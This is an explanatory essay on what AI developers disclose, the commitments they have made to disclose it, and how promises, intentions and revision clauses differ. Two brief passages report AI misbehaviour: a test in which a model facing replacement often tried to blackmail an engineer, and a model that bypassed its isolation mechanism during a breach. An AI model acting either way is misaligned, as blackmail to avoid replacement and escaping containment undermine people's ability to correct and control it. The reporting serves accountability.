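# AI companies' transparency commitments and why they may not last

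## What AI developers disclose and what they have promised to disclose

AI developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what text a model learned from, which dangerous tasks it could do in testing, and what instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. AI transparency is the practice of sharing some of this information. Developers publish test results, safety policies, the rules they want a model to follow and sometimes the model itself. Most of these disclosures began voluntarily. Laws now require some of them, but many still depend on commitments, which are public statements by which a company accepts an obligation to act in a certain way. The most important companies here are those that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta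 and xAI.

### The kinds of disclosure

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, and it usually appears on the day of release. Some developers publish a shorter "model card". Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 covers many tests. In one, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail him. Business customers read system cards to decide what they can safely use a model for, and outside researchers read them for problems worth studying. Anyone can test the released model, but outsiders can't reconstruct how it behaved before the developer added safeguards, which tests the developer ran, or how the developer responded to bad results.

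Developers set the standard for judging test results in a safety framework, a published policy on how they test frontier models for severe risks and what they do when they find such risks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, defines "critical capability levels", such as the point at which a model could give serious help to someone planning a mass-casualty attack, and describes the security and deployment measures that go with them. Regulators and safety researchers use frameworks to check whether a company did what it said it would. Without a framework, a reader could learn from a system card that a model did well on a virology test but not know whether the company considered that a reason to hold the model back.

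Companies publish system cards when they release models, but a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Anthropic's Risk Report, introduced with its February 2026 policy, is a periodic published assessment of the overall risk from the company's models, so it can cover matters that a system card would not. Without these reports, policymakers and researchers would have to work out from many separate system cards whether Anthropic considers the overall risk acceptable, and why.

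Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which covers, among other things, whose instructions the model should follow when OpenAI, the business that built an app and the person using the app want different things. Businesses that build on the model need to know this in advance. When a chatbot refuses a question or takes a side, critics can use the document to check whether the company intended that behavior or it is a fault.

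A system prompt is the set of instructions that a deployed model receives before each conversation. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. When a company keeps its prompt secret, users who notice that a chatbot's tone or politics changed overnight can't tell whether someone edited the prompt or the model itself changed.

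Model weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss, but it keeps those of its flagship models private. Researchers use open weights to study a model's internal workings and to repeat experiments on exactly the same model years later. If a company offers a model only over the internet, researchers can't repeat their experiments once the company retires it. Copies of released weights spread quickly, so a company can't really withdraw them.

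Full disclosure of training data is much rarer. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, releases the training corpus of its OLMo models, while the large commercial developers mostly offer a general description of theirs. Authors want the data to find out whether a company used their books, and researchers want it because a model may answer a test question correctly only because the answer was in its training data.

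Incident reports describe what went wrong once a system was running. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Such reports let other developers check their own systems for the same weakness. If companies keep incidents secret, outsiders can't tell whether a failure is isolated or part of a pattern.

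This last kind of disclosure is patchy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, looked at how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release, drawing on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. In Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), the leading organisations get credit for moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest for limited progress. The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it might do to jobs. Developers also report child sexual abuse material. How common other kinds of misuse are, nobody outside knows. (The review concerns effects after release, so it is no guide to the quality of system cards.)

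Partnership on AI warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Some events of 2026 fit that description. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary regime under which the government scrutinises frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In August the leading developers met officials at the White House to clear up confusion over the regulation of frontier models, and the government kept the resulting rulebook private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Private disclosure may well do more for safety than publication in some cases, because a government office can handle secrets and ask follow-up questions, but it does not help customers, authors or independent researchers.

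### Where developers have promised disclosure

**The White House commitments of 2023.** In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, accepted a slightly different version that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

Under the sixth commitment in the September edition, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promise to publish reports for all significant new public releases within scope. These reports should include the company's safety evaluations, serious limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They should also include results on dangerous capabilities, to the extent that the company can responsibly disclose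 them. Under the first commitment, companies also promise to describe their testing and safety procedures in the same reports.

Companies promised reports only for models "within scope". For the September signatories, this meant a model more powerful overall than the best one they already had, so a cheaper and weaker follow-up to a flagship was excluded. The July version was even narrower for a company behind the leaders, since it covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. The promise also applied only to public releases, so a company did not have to report on a model it used only internally. Within those limits, the promise was specific enough for outside researchers to score companies on it later. But the signatories did not appoint anyone to check compliance, and they intended all the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues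 came into force.

**The Seoul commitments of 2024.** The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and others followed. The signatories were more international than those of the American commitments. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, they included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China.

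Each signatory's main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The signatories also promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks, and to be open about how they carried out the framework, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They promised to share information too sensitive for the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Because the commitments named a document and a deadline, it was easy to see which companies had published something, but no official body was responsible for judging its quality.

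The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

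Most of the disclosure under the Code goes to officials. Signatories draw up technical documentation, give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and share part of it with businesses that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models also send the AI Office a safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. Under the Code, the public gets only summaries of the frameworks and model reports, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. But the AI Office, which has statutory authority, monitors whether signatories follow the Code.

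**The White House accord of 2026.** On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times). Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the three earlier documents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have now signed all four.

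The accord consists of four "layers of controls and audits", quoted at length by the conservative news site The Western Journal in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). First, a company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developer intends) in training and in use, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure they do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team is to check that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them as well. Fourth, an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. None of the four layers involves publishing anything. Deutscher pointed out that the six companies already had several of the practices in place.

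How firmly the companies bound themselves is debatable. A former official on the US committee that vets foreign investment complained, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. That is a fair reading of the main sentence. But in a later passage, quoted in The Western Journal, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which clearly reads as a commitment, though a loose one.

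The accord sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and does not name the auditors, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* noted. The administration has since added some supervision. In October Trump created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" under four senior officials, with 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. So far, the only people checking on each company are its own staff, its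 own directors and an auditor it hires. The companies also agreed to announce, by the end of December, a process for putting the controls in place. This is the closest the arrangement comes to a promise of disclosure, and it covers only a plan.

**Companies' own policies.** The most detailed promises are often those a company makes alone. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, the results in each category of severe risk and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic's February 2026 policy provides for the Risk Reports. Because a company writes such a policy to fit its own models, the policy can be far more exact than anything sixteen companies would sign together. The company also mostly judges for itself whether it has complied, though outside evaluators do some of the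 checking. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using outside evaluators before the accord.

### Promises to disclose and promises about conduct

A promise to publish the results of a dangerous-capability test is a transparency promise, whereas a promise to stop training if the results are bad is about conduct. A company can break either promise while keeping the other. For example, it might publish alarming results on time but continue training, or stop training without telling anyone why.

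People confuse commitments to disclose information with other safety commitments partly because companies sign them together. The sixth of the eight commitments companies made in 2023 covers public reporting, while others cover protecting model weights, paying people who find flaws and researching societal risks. In Seoul, the companies signed a single document promising to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. A headline about "AI safety commitments" could refer to either kind, so a reader who hears that a company has dropped one may not learn which kind it was.

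Safety frameworks also make it easy to confuse disclosure with promises about conduct, because they are disclosures that consist largely of such promises. If a company deleted a pledge to pause from its framework and posted the new version the same day with the changes marked, it would still be transparent, perhaps even exemplary, but it would have dropped a promise about its conduct. Someone who had treated the published framework as the safeguard might see it still on the website and conclude that little had changed.

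People confuse disclosure with good conduct partly because outsiders usually need disclosure to check conduct. Anyone who looks can see that a system card is missing, but not everyone can tell when one is misleading. Only insiders know whether a company really restricted access to its model weights or delayed a training run, unless the company tells others or someone else finds out. Campaigners who care mainly about conduct therefore often ask for transparency first, and it is then easy to treat a published report as proof of good behaviour.

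The 2026 accord provides for audits and reports, but the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. If an auditor found a serious fault in a model and the board had engineers repair it, the company could comply fully with the accord without ever telling the public.

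## Commitment, stated intention and report of current practice

In December the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but said only that they "will aim" to convene their board committees by the end of January. A company that has no auditor on 1 January has broken its word, but one whose committee first meets in March has only missed a target.

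Companies talk about their own disclosures in three main ways. In a statement of current practice, a company tells people what it does now. In a statement of intention, it tells them what it plans or aims to do, without accepting an obligation to do it. In a commitment, or promise, it accepts that obligation. Philosophers have written a great deal about these distinctions, mostly as they arise between two people. Most of this work also applies to companies, but it is harder to apply when a company makes a promise to nobody in particular, as companies often do.

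### What a speaker does by speaking

J. L. Austin pointed out in *How To Do Things with Words* that many first-person sentences perform an act rather than report something true or false. A man who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. Austin called such utterances performatives and counted "I promise" among them. A promise is therefore neither true nor false, though its maker can keep it or break it.

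Someone who promises without meaning to perform has promised in bad faith, but he has still promised. Austin disliked the view that a promise is an inner act of will and the words only its outward sign, because it gives a way out to anyone who claims, like Hippolytus in Euripides's play, that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to a commitment without discovering what its chief executive privately meant by "we commit". A performative can also fail altogether. If a ship's purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, the couple is not married.

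John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorted utterances mainly by their purpose. People describe things to represent how they are, and they promise in order to take on an obligation. Searle added that a description is supposed to match the world, while someone who makes a promise is supposed to make the world match it. He illustrated this with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes, so that the two lists should end up identical. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can fix the mistake by correcting his list. The shopper was supposed to buy bacon, so he can't fix his mistake by changing his.

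A company that describes its current practice on a web page ought to update the page when the practice changes. But if the company promised to do something and didn't, editing the page doesn't undo the broken promise, though fewer people may notice it.

Searle treated expressing an intention as an act in its own right, and held that everyone who promises also expresses an intention. That is why "I promise to come but I don't intend to" sounds absurd, while "We intend to publish the results, but we don't promise to" does not. A reader can test an unclear sentence by adding "but we don't promise to". The addition sounds natural after "we aim to publish" but like a retraction after "we will publish a report with every release".

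Newspapers often blur the difference between a commitment and a stated intention by reporting that a company "announced" that it would publish something. Searle observed that anyone who announces something must also be stating, promising or ordering it, so readers need the company's own words to find out which. Calling itself "deeply" committed to transparency doesn't make a company's commitment testable. Unless the company also says what it will publish and when, nobody can show that it failed.

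### Why a promise creates an obligation

It is a little strange that anyone can create a duty by speaking, and Hume compared it to transubstantiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts explanations of this into several families, two of which differ on what a company owes if it avoided the word "promise".

On one view, people have a power to change their own duties by communicating that they are doing so. Joseph Raz argued that they have this power because it is valuable. It lets them commit themselves to others, which makes cooperation and trust easier. David Owens put more weight on authority. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I may want that right for its own sake, apart from wanting to know whether you will turn up. Owens's definition, quoted in Liberman (2020), requires the speaker to communicate an intention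 to change the obligation. A company that writes only "we intend to publish" has communicated no such intention, so on this view it has no promissory obligation.

T. M. Scanlon started from the expectations that a promise produces. His principle of fidelity, or Principle F, has six conditions, which are roughly as follows. A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something unless B consents to A's not doing it. A knows that B wants this assurance, acts in order to give it, and has good reason to think he has succeeded. B knows what A believes and intends, A intends B to know this and knows that B does, and B knows that A has this intention and knowledge. If these conditions are met, A must do it unless B consents otherwise or A has some special justification.

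Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that promising is one way to meet these conditions, but that a speaker may be able to meet them without it. Thomsen also stresses that the hearer wants more than peace of mind. A mother who makes her son promise to look after his younger brother abroad wants the younger boy to be safe. Similarly, a hospital that buys access to a model wants to read the test results, and would take little comfort from having expected them if they never arrived.

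Hume and Rawls held different forms of an older view that promising depends on a social practice. Rawls argued that people who break promises free-ride on a fair practice that others uphold. This explains why other AI developers might resent a company that breaks its word, since the public will then discount their pledges too. But it does not explain well whom the company has wronged. Passi (2023) points out in *Promising by Normative Assurance* that if I promise to water my mother's flowers and forget, a bystander may disapprove, but only my mother can forgive me.

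A company's commitment seems to remain a commitment however little anyone trusts it. Scanlon's theory, however, has the odd consequence that a developer could escape its duties by becoming sufficiently unreliable. He discussed a friend who has broken so many promises to repay money that nobody expects him to keep the next one, and without that expectation Principle F creates no obligation. Passi offers a counterexample. An unreliable friend, Abe, promises to help an artist install a work, and the artist accepts without believing him. Abe still wrongs her if he stays away. Passi's explanation, which seems right, is that Abe has assured the artist that not coming would wrong her, and she can accept this assurance without predicting that he will come.

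### Four tests

The three kinds of statement give different answers to four questions.

| | Current practice | Intention | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would make it false or broken? | The company was not doing this when it said so | The company had no such plan when it spoke | The company does not do it |
| Does a change of mind need anyone's release? | No | No | Yes, unless the company has a special justification |
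| Does the company owe notice or reasons? | It should correct the statement if it is still on display | Usually not, but it should warn people whom it encouraged to plan around it | It owes both, and still owes performance |
| What may a hearer reasonably rely on? | The facts at the time | The existence of a plan, which may change | Performance, with a right to complain if it does not come |

A company has no mind, so its intentions have to be judged by what it has decided and arranged. Signs that it intends to publish a system card are that someone with authority has decided to publish one, a team has been assigned to write it, and the launch schedule leaves the team time to finish. If none of this is true, a company that says "we intend to" probably has no such intention.

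Raz's account helps to explain why an intention is easier to drop than a promise. He argued that a promise gives its maker a reason to perform and also a reason to disregard most of the ordinary considerations against performing. A company that only planned to publish can reconsider if it gets an embarrassing test result on launch day, but a company that promised to publish should not count the embarrassment as a reason against doing so.

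The special justifications that release a promisor are also fairly narrow. *Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn, 2021) reports that Scanlon's list of them includes emergencies and promises extracted by threats. Lewinsohn considers adding dramatic and unforeseen changes of circumstance, of the kind that excuse performance of a contract. Commercial pressure is hard to fit into Scanlon's list or Lewinsohn's addition, because any developer could foresee it when making the promise.

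People also use "rely" in two senses. A customer may rely on a company's next system card in the sense that he expects the company to publish it. A long record of publication is good evidence that it will, perhaps better evidence than a promise from a company that has never published one. He may also rely on the card as something the company owes him, but only a commitment clearly creates that obligation.

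### One release, three sentences

Suppose a developer puts one of three sentences on its website in January, then releases a major new model on 3 March without a system card.

The first statement, "We publish a system card with each major model," was true in January if earlier major models had cards and the company had not already decided to stop. It became untrue on 3 March, and the company should correct it. If the company had removed the statement on 2 March, it would never have told anyone anything false. A customer who was counting on the card made a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong. He has reason to trust the company less, but the company does not owe him the card.

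If the company wrote "We intend to publish a system card with each major model", the missing card doesn't by itself show whether the January statement was honest. A team may have written most of the card before executives dropped it in the last week because the cybersecurity results looked bad. In that case the statement was honest, and the company later changed its mind for a discreditable reason. But if nobody was ever assigned to write a card, the statement was deceptive, even if a public outcry had later shamed the company into producing one. Outsiders usually can't find out which happened without a leak or a lawsuit.

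If the company said "We commit to publish a system card with each major model" and releases a major model without one on 3 March, it has broken its commitment whatever its reasons, though they affect how much blame it deserves. If the card would have described a security hole that attackers could exploit that week, the company might well be justified in holding back that passage. It could hardly justify holding back the whole document, and it would owe the public an explanation that day and the missing passage once it had closed the hole. Publishing the card three weeks later repairs some of the harm but doesn't meet the commitment, which was to publish it with the model.

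In all three cases the company might reply that the model was not "major", and a firmer verb would not prevent that dispute over scope.

### Sentences from developers' own documents

Real sentences are harder to classify, but the same questions work for most of them. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote "We will release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments, and listed what the information would include. This is a commitment because the company was writing about its own conduct, in a policy, and in enough detail for readers to notice an omission. The word "will" can also introduce a forecast, but Lewinsohn notes that a person can promise by saying "I will" in a suitable context.

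In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind stated an intention rather than a commitment: if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". Google could keep such a discovery to itself without breaking its word in this document. But Google had also signed the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to share sensitive information with trusted bodies such as their home governments, so someone who read only the framework would underestimate what Google had accepted.

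One passage of OpenAI's 2018 Charter combines a commitment, a report of current practice and a forecast. OpenAI says it is "committed to providing public goods" that help society on the way to advanced AI, a commitment so loose that it would be hard to break. It then says that "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research", where "today" clearly marks current practice. Finally, it says it expects safety and security concerns to reduce such publishing. A reader who remembered only "committed" and "publishing" would wrongly think OpenAI had promised to keep publishing most of its research, a promise it took some care not to make.

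The accord's main sentence expresses an opinion, not a commitment, an intention or a report of current practice. A company could sincerely "believe" that companies "should" adopt certain controls and still do nothing. The December wording about board committees, "will aim", states an intention, even though it comes with a date. The deadline makes it easier to see whether a company did what it planned, but does not make the plan a commitment.

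### Hard cases

The sentence "We publish a system card with each major model" can be read as a description or a commitment, because English speakers use the present tense for both habits and rules. A shop that puts "We refund within 30 days" on its door is telling customers its rule for future refunds. The right reading depends largely on the setting. In a blog post about how the company operates, the sentence is most naturally a description, since a drafter who wanted to promise could have written "will". In a document that the company calls its policy, addressed to the people the policy is supposed to protect, it looks much more like a commitment. Even as a description, though, it describes a policy that is in force, not just past releases. If the company has already decided to skip the next card, the sentence is false before the next model appears.

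Some companies might title a page "Our commitments" but write mostly that they "aim to" or will "explore" various things. Read generously, such a company has committed to trying and exploring. It would break its word if it did nothing, but it could hold two meetings about publishing its training data, decide against it, and truthfully report that it had explored the idea. It couldn't complain much if the public felt cheated, since it chose the title. Mixing plans and commitments under one title also goes against the advice of AI Lab Watch, a project that lists developers' commitments. It recommends that developers sometimes explain their plans for various situations and distinguish this from making binding commitments.

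A company may also learn that people wrongly believe it has made a promise, perhaps because a journalist wrote "pledges" where the company wrote "plans". The company did not deliberately create this expectation, so Principle F does not require it to do what people expect. But it should correct the error, because it could do so in one sentence and may be gaining customers from the mistake. If its press office circulates the article, the company begins to create the expectation itself.

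Whether an employee's assurance commits the company depends partly on the employee's authority. An engineer who tells a conference audience that the company would never release a model without a card is like Austin's purser. He may be sincere, and he may well be obliged himself to speak up if the company changes course, but he can't commit the company. A chief executive who says the same thing in an interview is much more like the captain. Cases in between are harder, such as when recruiters and researchers all give candidates the same assurance for years and management knows, but the written policy doesn't contain it. No single employee had the authority to promise, but the company let its staff create an expectation that it found useful, so it can't settle the matter by pointing to the written policy. In 2026, what Anthropic's staff had said about its safety policy became part of the dispute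 over that policy.

Lastly, a company may publish cards for years without ever having promised to. People can reasonably predict from this record that it will continue, but if it stops without telling anyone, this is a lapse rather than a breach. According to a popular story, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his afternoon walk, but he would not have wronged them by staying at home. If the company cites its record to gain people's trust, however, they might reasonably expect it to warn them before it stops.

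### Inviting reliance without promising

In several of these cases a company avoided promising but encouraged people to count on it. The argument that such encouragement can still oblige the company follows Scanlon closely.

1. The company tells customers and researchers that it publishes system cards, partly to win their trust, and so deliberately leads them to expect the next one.
2. It knows that they want to be able to count on the card.
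3. It has good reason to believe that they now do so, and both sides are aware of all this.
4. It could easily have qualified the expectation, for example by adding that it might change its mind.
5. Anyone who openly gives others an assurance they want about his own conduct, when he could easily have qualified it, must act accordingly unless they consent or he has a special justification.
6. So the company must publish the next card, although it never promised to.

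The first three premises are factual claims that are probably true of some companies. The argument depends almost entirely on the fifth. Scanlon defended it, as Thomsen explains, by comparing burdens. A speaker who wants to stay free only has to say "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind", which is a small burden compared with the hearer's interest in knowing what to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson the related view that a promise is an invitation to rely on the speaker, which means both expecting him to do something and planning around it.

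Companies can reply that their audience is responsible for reading the text. The company chose "intend" over "commit", any adult speaker of English knows the difference, and a bank that buys access to a model has lawyers who should notice it. If every stated plan became binding as soon as someone relied on it, companies would keep their plans to themselves and the public would know less. This argument is persuasive where the company wrote "we intend to", because that verb already expresses most of the qualification that Scanlon asked for. It is much less persuasive where a company advertised its cards prominently and put the qualification in a footnote, or where the readers were academics and members of the public with no lawyers to consult.

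Lewinsohn's objection goes deeper, since he denies the fifth premise even for a hearer who has understood everything correctly. He imagines a high-school senior, Jacob, whose father is afraid that he will enlist in a war. Jacob reassures him by sincerely explaining that he disapproves of the war, has shin splints, and has fallen in love and plans to go to university with his girlfriend. Then the relationship ends, he hears of boots that would protect his legs, the enemy kills a friend of his, and he decides to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob meets the conditions of Principle F but does not owe it to his father to stay at home, though he would if he had promised to. Defenders of Scanlon might reply that Jacob's assurance did not take the form required by the clause about the father's consent. Lewinsohn gives counterexamples to several readings of that clause and concludes that the only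 reading that excludes all such cases already requires a promise.

A developer can easily be in Jacob's position. Suppose it explains that it publishes cards because large customers insist on them and because they help it recruit researchers. Customers believe this, with good reason, and stop worrying. Two years later, large customers no longer insist on the cards and researchers join without them. The developer's assurance was honest when it gave it, but it no longer has those reasons to publish.

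Lewinsohn also doubts that disclaimers are as easy to add as Scanlon supposed, because a son who reassures his father may find it awkward to say that he isn't promising anything. This objection has little force for companies, whose lawyers routinely add disclaimers without offending anyone. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for a developer than for Jacob, but the fifth remains doubtful for both.

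The argument probably proves something weaker than its conclusion. Scanlon proposed other principles about misleading people besides Principle F, and Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) notes that these let the speaker either warn the hearer that she is mistaken or compensate her for her losses. Only Principle F requires the speaker to do what he led her to expect. Even someone who agrees with Lewinsohn about Jacob may think that Jacob should telephone his father before signing up. Likewise, a developer that has invited people to rely on its cards without promising them need not keep publishing them, but it should give customers enough notice to make other arrangements.

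A company that never meant to publish at all is in a worse position. Under Scanlon's Principle M, which Lee, in *Scanlon's Principle M*, reproduces, it is wrong to get someone to do something by leading him to expect a return that one has no intention of giving, when one can foresee that he will lose significantly by it. A developer that wins a contract by stating an intention to publish, with no such plan, does this without promising anything. (Courts apply tests of their own to statements on which others have relied.)

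### Who could release a company from a public promise?

If I promise you a lift and you decide to walk, you can release me from the promise. Hobbes thought that being owed something includes this power. He argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a man who is bound only to himself is not bound. When a company makes a promise to "the public", it isn't obvious who can release it. If the company can release itself, Hobbes would say that it never had an obligation.

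Some commitments have a definite recipient. Companies made the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration, and the Seoul signatories signed at the invitation of the British and South Korean governments. A government can accept a promise, record it and agree to end it. But the commitments were meant to benefit other people too, including researchers who use the companies' reports. If an official privately told a company that it no longer needed to publish reports, those researchers would have good reason to feel that the official had given away something of theirs.

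At the other extreme, the promisee might be everyone. Each person could then release the company only from what it owed to them, so a general release would be impossible in practice. Acceptance is also a problem. Stephen Darwall argues that a promise, like a gift, exists only if the recipient accepts it or at least does not reject it, and most of the public has never heard of system cards. This may be less of a problem if Hallie Liberto is right that people who are absent or not yet specified can accept a promise after the obligation has begun. On her view, a researcher who first reads a company's policy two years after it appeared could accept a promise that already bound the company.

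The philosopher Kyle Fruh treats oaths, such as those doctors swear, as obligations without a promisee. A company that solemnly pledges something to humanity may be taking such an oath. That would explain why the pledge feels binding even though nobody accepted it. But it would also mean that nobody is personally wronged when the company breaks the pledge, which seems false of a customer who bought a product because of it.

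The promisees are probably the people the company was trying to reassure, such as its customers, the researchers who use its reports and the officials who held off regulating because of them. They have a real complaint if the company breaks its word, but they have no chairman or vote, so they can't release the company from its promise as a group. A legislature could plausibly act for them, as parents can accept a promise on behalf of their young children. The company could not, since it would be excusing itself.

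A company that withdraws a public promise by publishing a new version of its policy has therefore given notice, but it has not been released from the promise. Notice may be enough if the company reserved a right to revise the promise when making it. Otherwise, the company needs a justification that the people who relied on the promise could reasonably accept, and it should state that justification publicly because they have no other way to judge it.

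A company can avoid part of the problem by specifying in advance when its commitment applies. For measures that are costly and ineffective for one developer to take alone, AI Lab Watch suggests that the developer commit to taking them if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and explain how they could give that assurance. If the others refuse, the developer does not need to be released from its commitment, because it never promised to act without them.

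## Commitments that reserve a right to withdraw

A developer can limit a promise by agreeing to act only if its rivals do. Developers also limit promises in other ways, most often by reserving a right to change the document that contains them. A promise subject to that right is a revocable commitment, and the words that reserve the right are its revision clause. Other clauses leave the promise in force but narrow what it covers. Two companies could both write "we will publish our test results" and have very different obligations to the public because of a paragraph near the end that few people read.

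### Rights to revise

Some revision clauses have no conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes itself as "a living document" that "will be updated", a phrase that OpenAI (2023) had already used in the first edition. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. These steps restrain OpenAI's staff but do not oblige the company to warn the public before a change or explain it afterwards. OpenAI attached a list of twelve key changes to the 2025 edition, some with reasons, but did not promise to do the same for later editions.

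OpenAI committed to more in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Under the framework, it submits material changes to a committee of its board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It also publishes the changes and its justifications "within 30 days of the update", a period that Californian law also sets. Outsiders therefore get reasons, but they may get them up to a month after the change, too late to prepare for it. The directors can object, though "for oversight" does not clearly mean that the change needs their approval.

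The stricter rule covers only the newer document. When it published that document, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the Preparedness Framework is where it promised to release test results for major deployments. (Anthropic has also reserved a right to revise its safety policy, and used it in February 2026.)

### Ending events and competitor clauses

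Some commitments can end without anyone withdrawing them. The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 wrote that they "intend" the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not specify whose regulations. California and the EU now both require frontier developers to report on safety, so a signatory could argue that its promise of public reports has already ended. Critics could reply that the companies made the commitments to an American president and meant federal rules.

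It is also unclear whether a law on one subject would end all eight commitments or only the one it replaces. The narrower reading better fits the commitments' purpose, which the companies described as a step towards a legal regime. A law on safety reports would not help people tell whether a video is AI-generated, which another of the commitments covers. The phrase "the same issues" could cause more trouble, because a law requiring developers to send their test results to a government office in confidence would arguably cover the same issues as the public reports. The companies could then stop publishing those reports, and the public would get no replacement.

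A company that left early would have a weak defence if it pointed to the verb "intend" and said that it had only changed its plans. In a separate sentence the companies "commit to publish" the reports, and that promise would have had no end without the sentence about duration. The sentence about duration gives the signatories one way out, and it would be odd to read it as also letting them leave whenever their plans change.

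A competitor clause relaxes a commitment if rival developers do not observe something similar. OpenAI's applies if another company develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards that it requires for the same kind of capability, such as cyberattacks, but only on these conditions:

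- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI shortened the main clause to "we may adjust our requirements" and put the conditions in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reported that some criticism of the new edition centred on the shortened line. A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help with an attack if anyone can already plan it with a rival's unprotected model. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met each condition, and it could very easily surpass the safeguards of a rival that has almost none.

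The clause matters less for transparency than its reputation suggests, because it covers safeguards and not publication. OpenAI could not use it to stop releasing test results on the ground that a rival had stopped, and if it did use the clause it would have to publish more than before. To publish less, it would need its general right to revise. (Anthropic's 2026 policy also makes some promises depend on competitors.)

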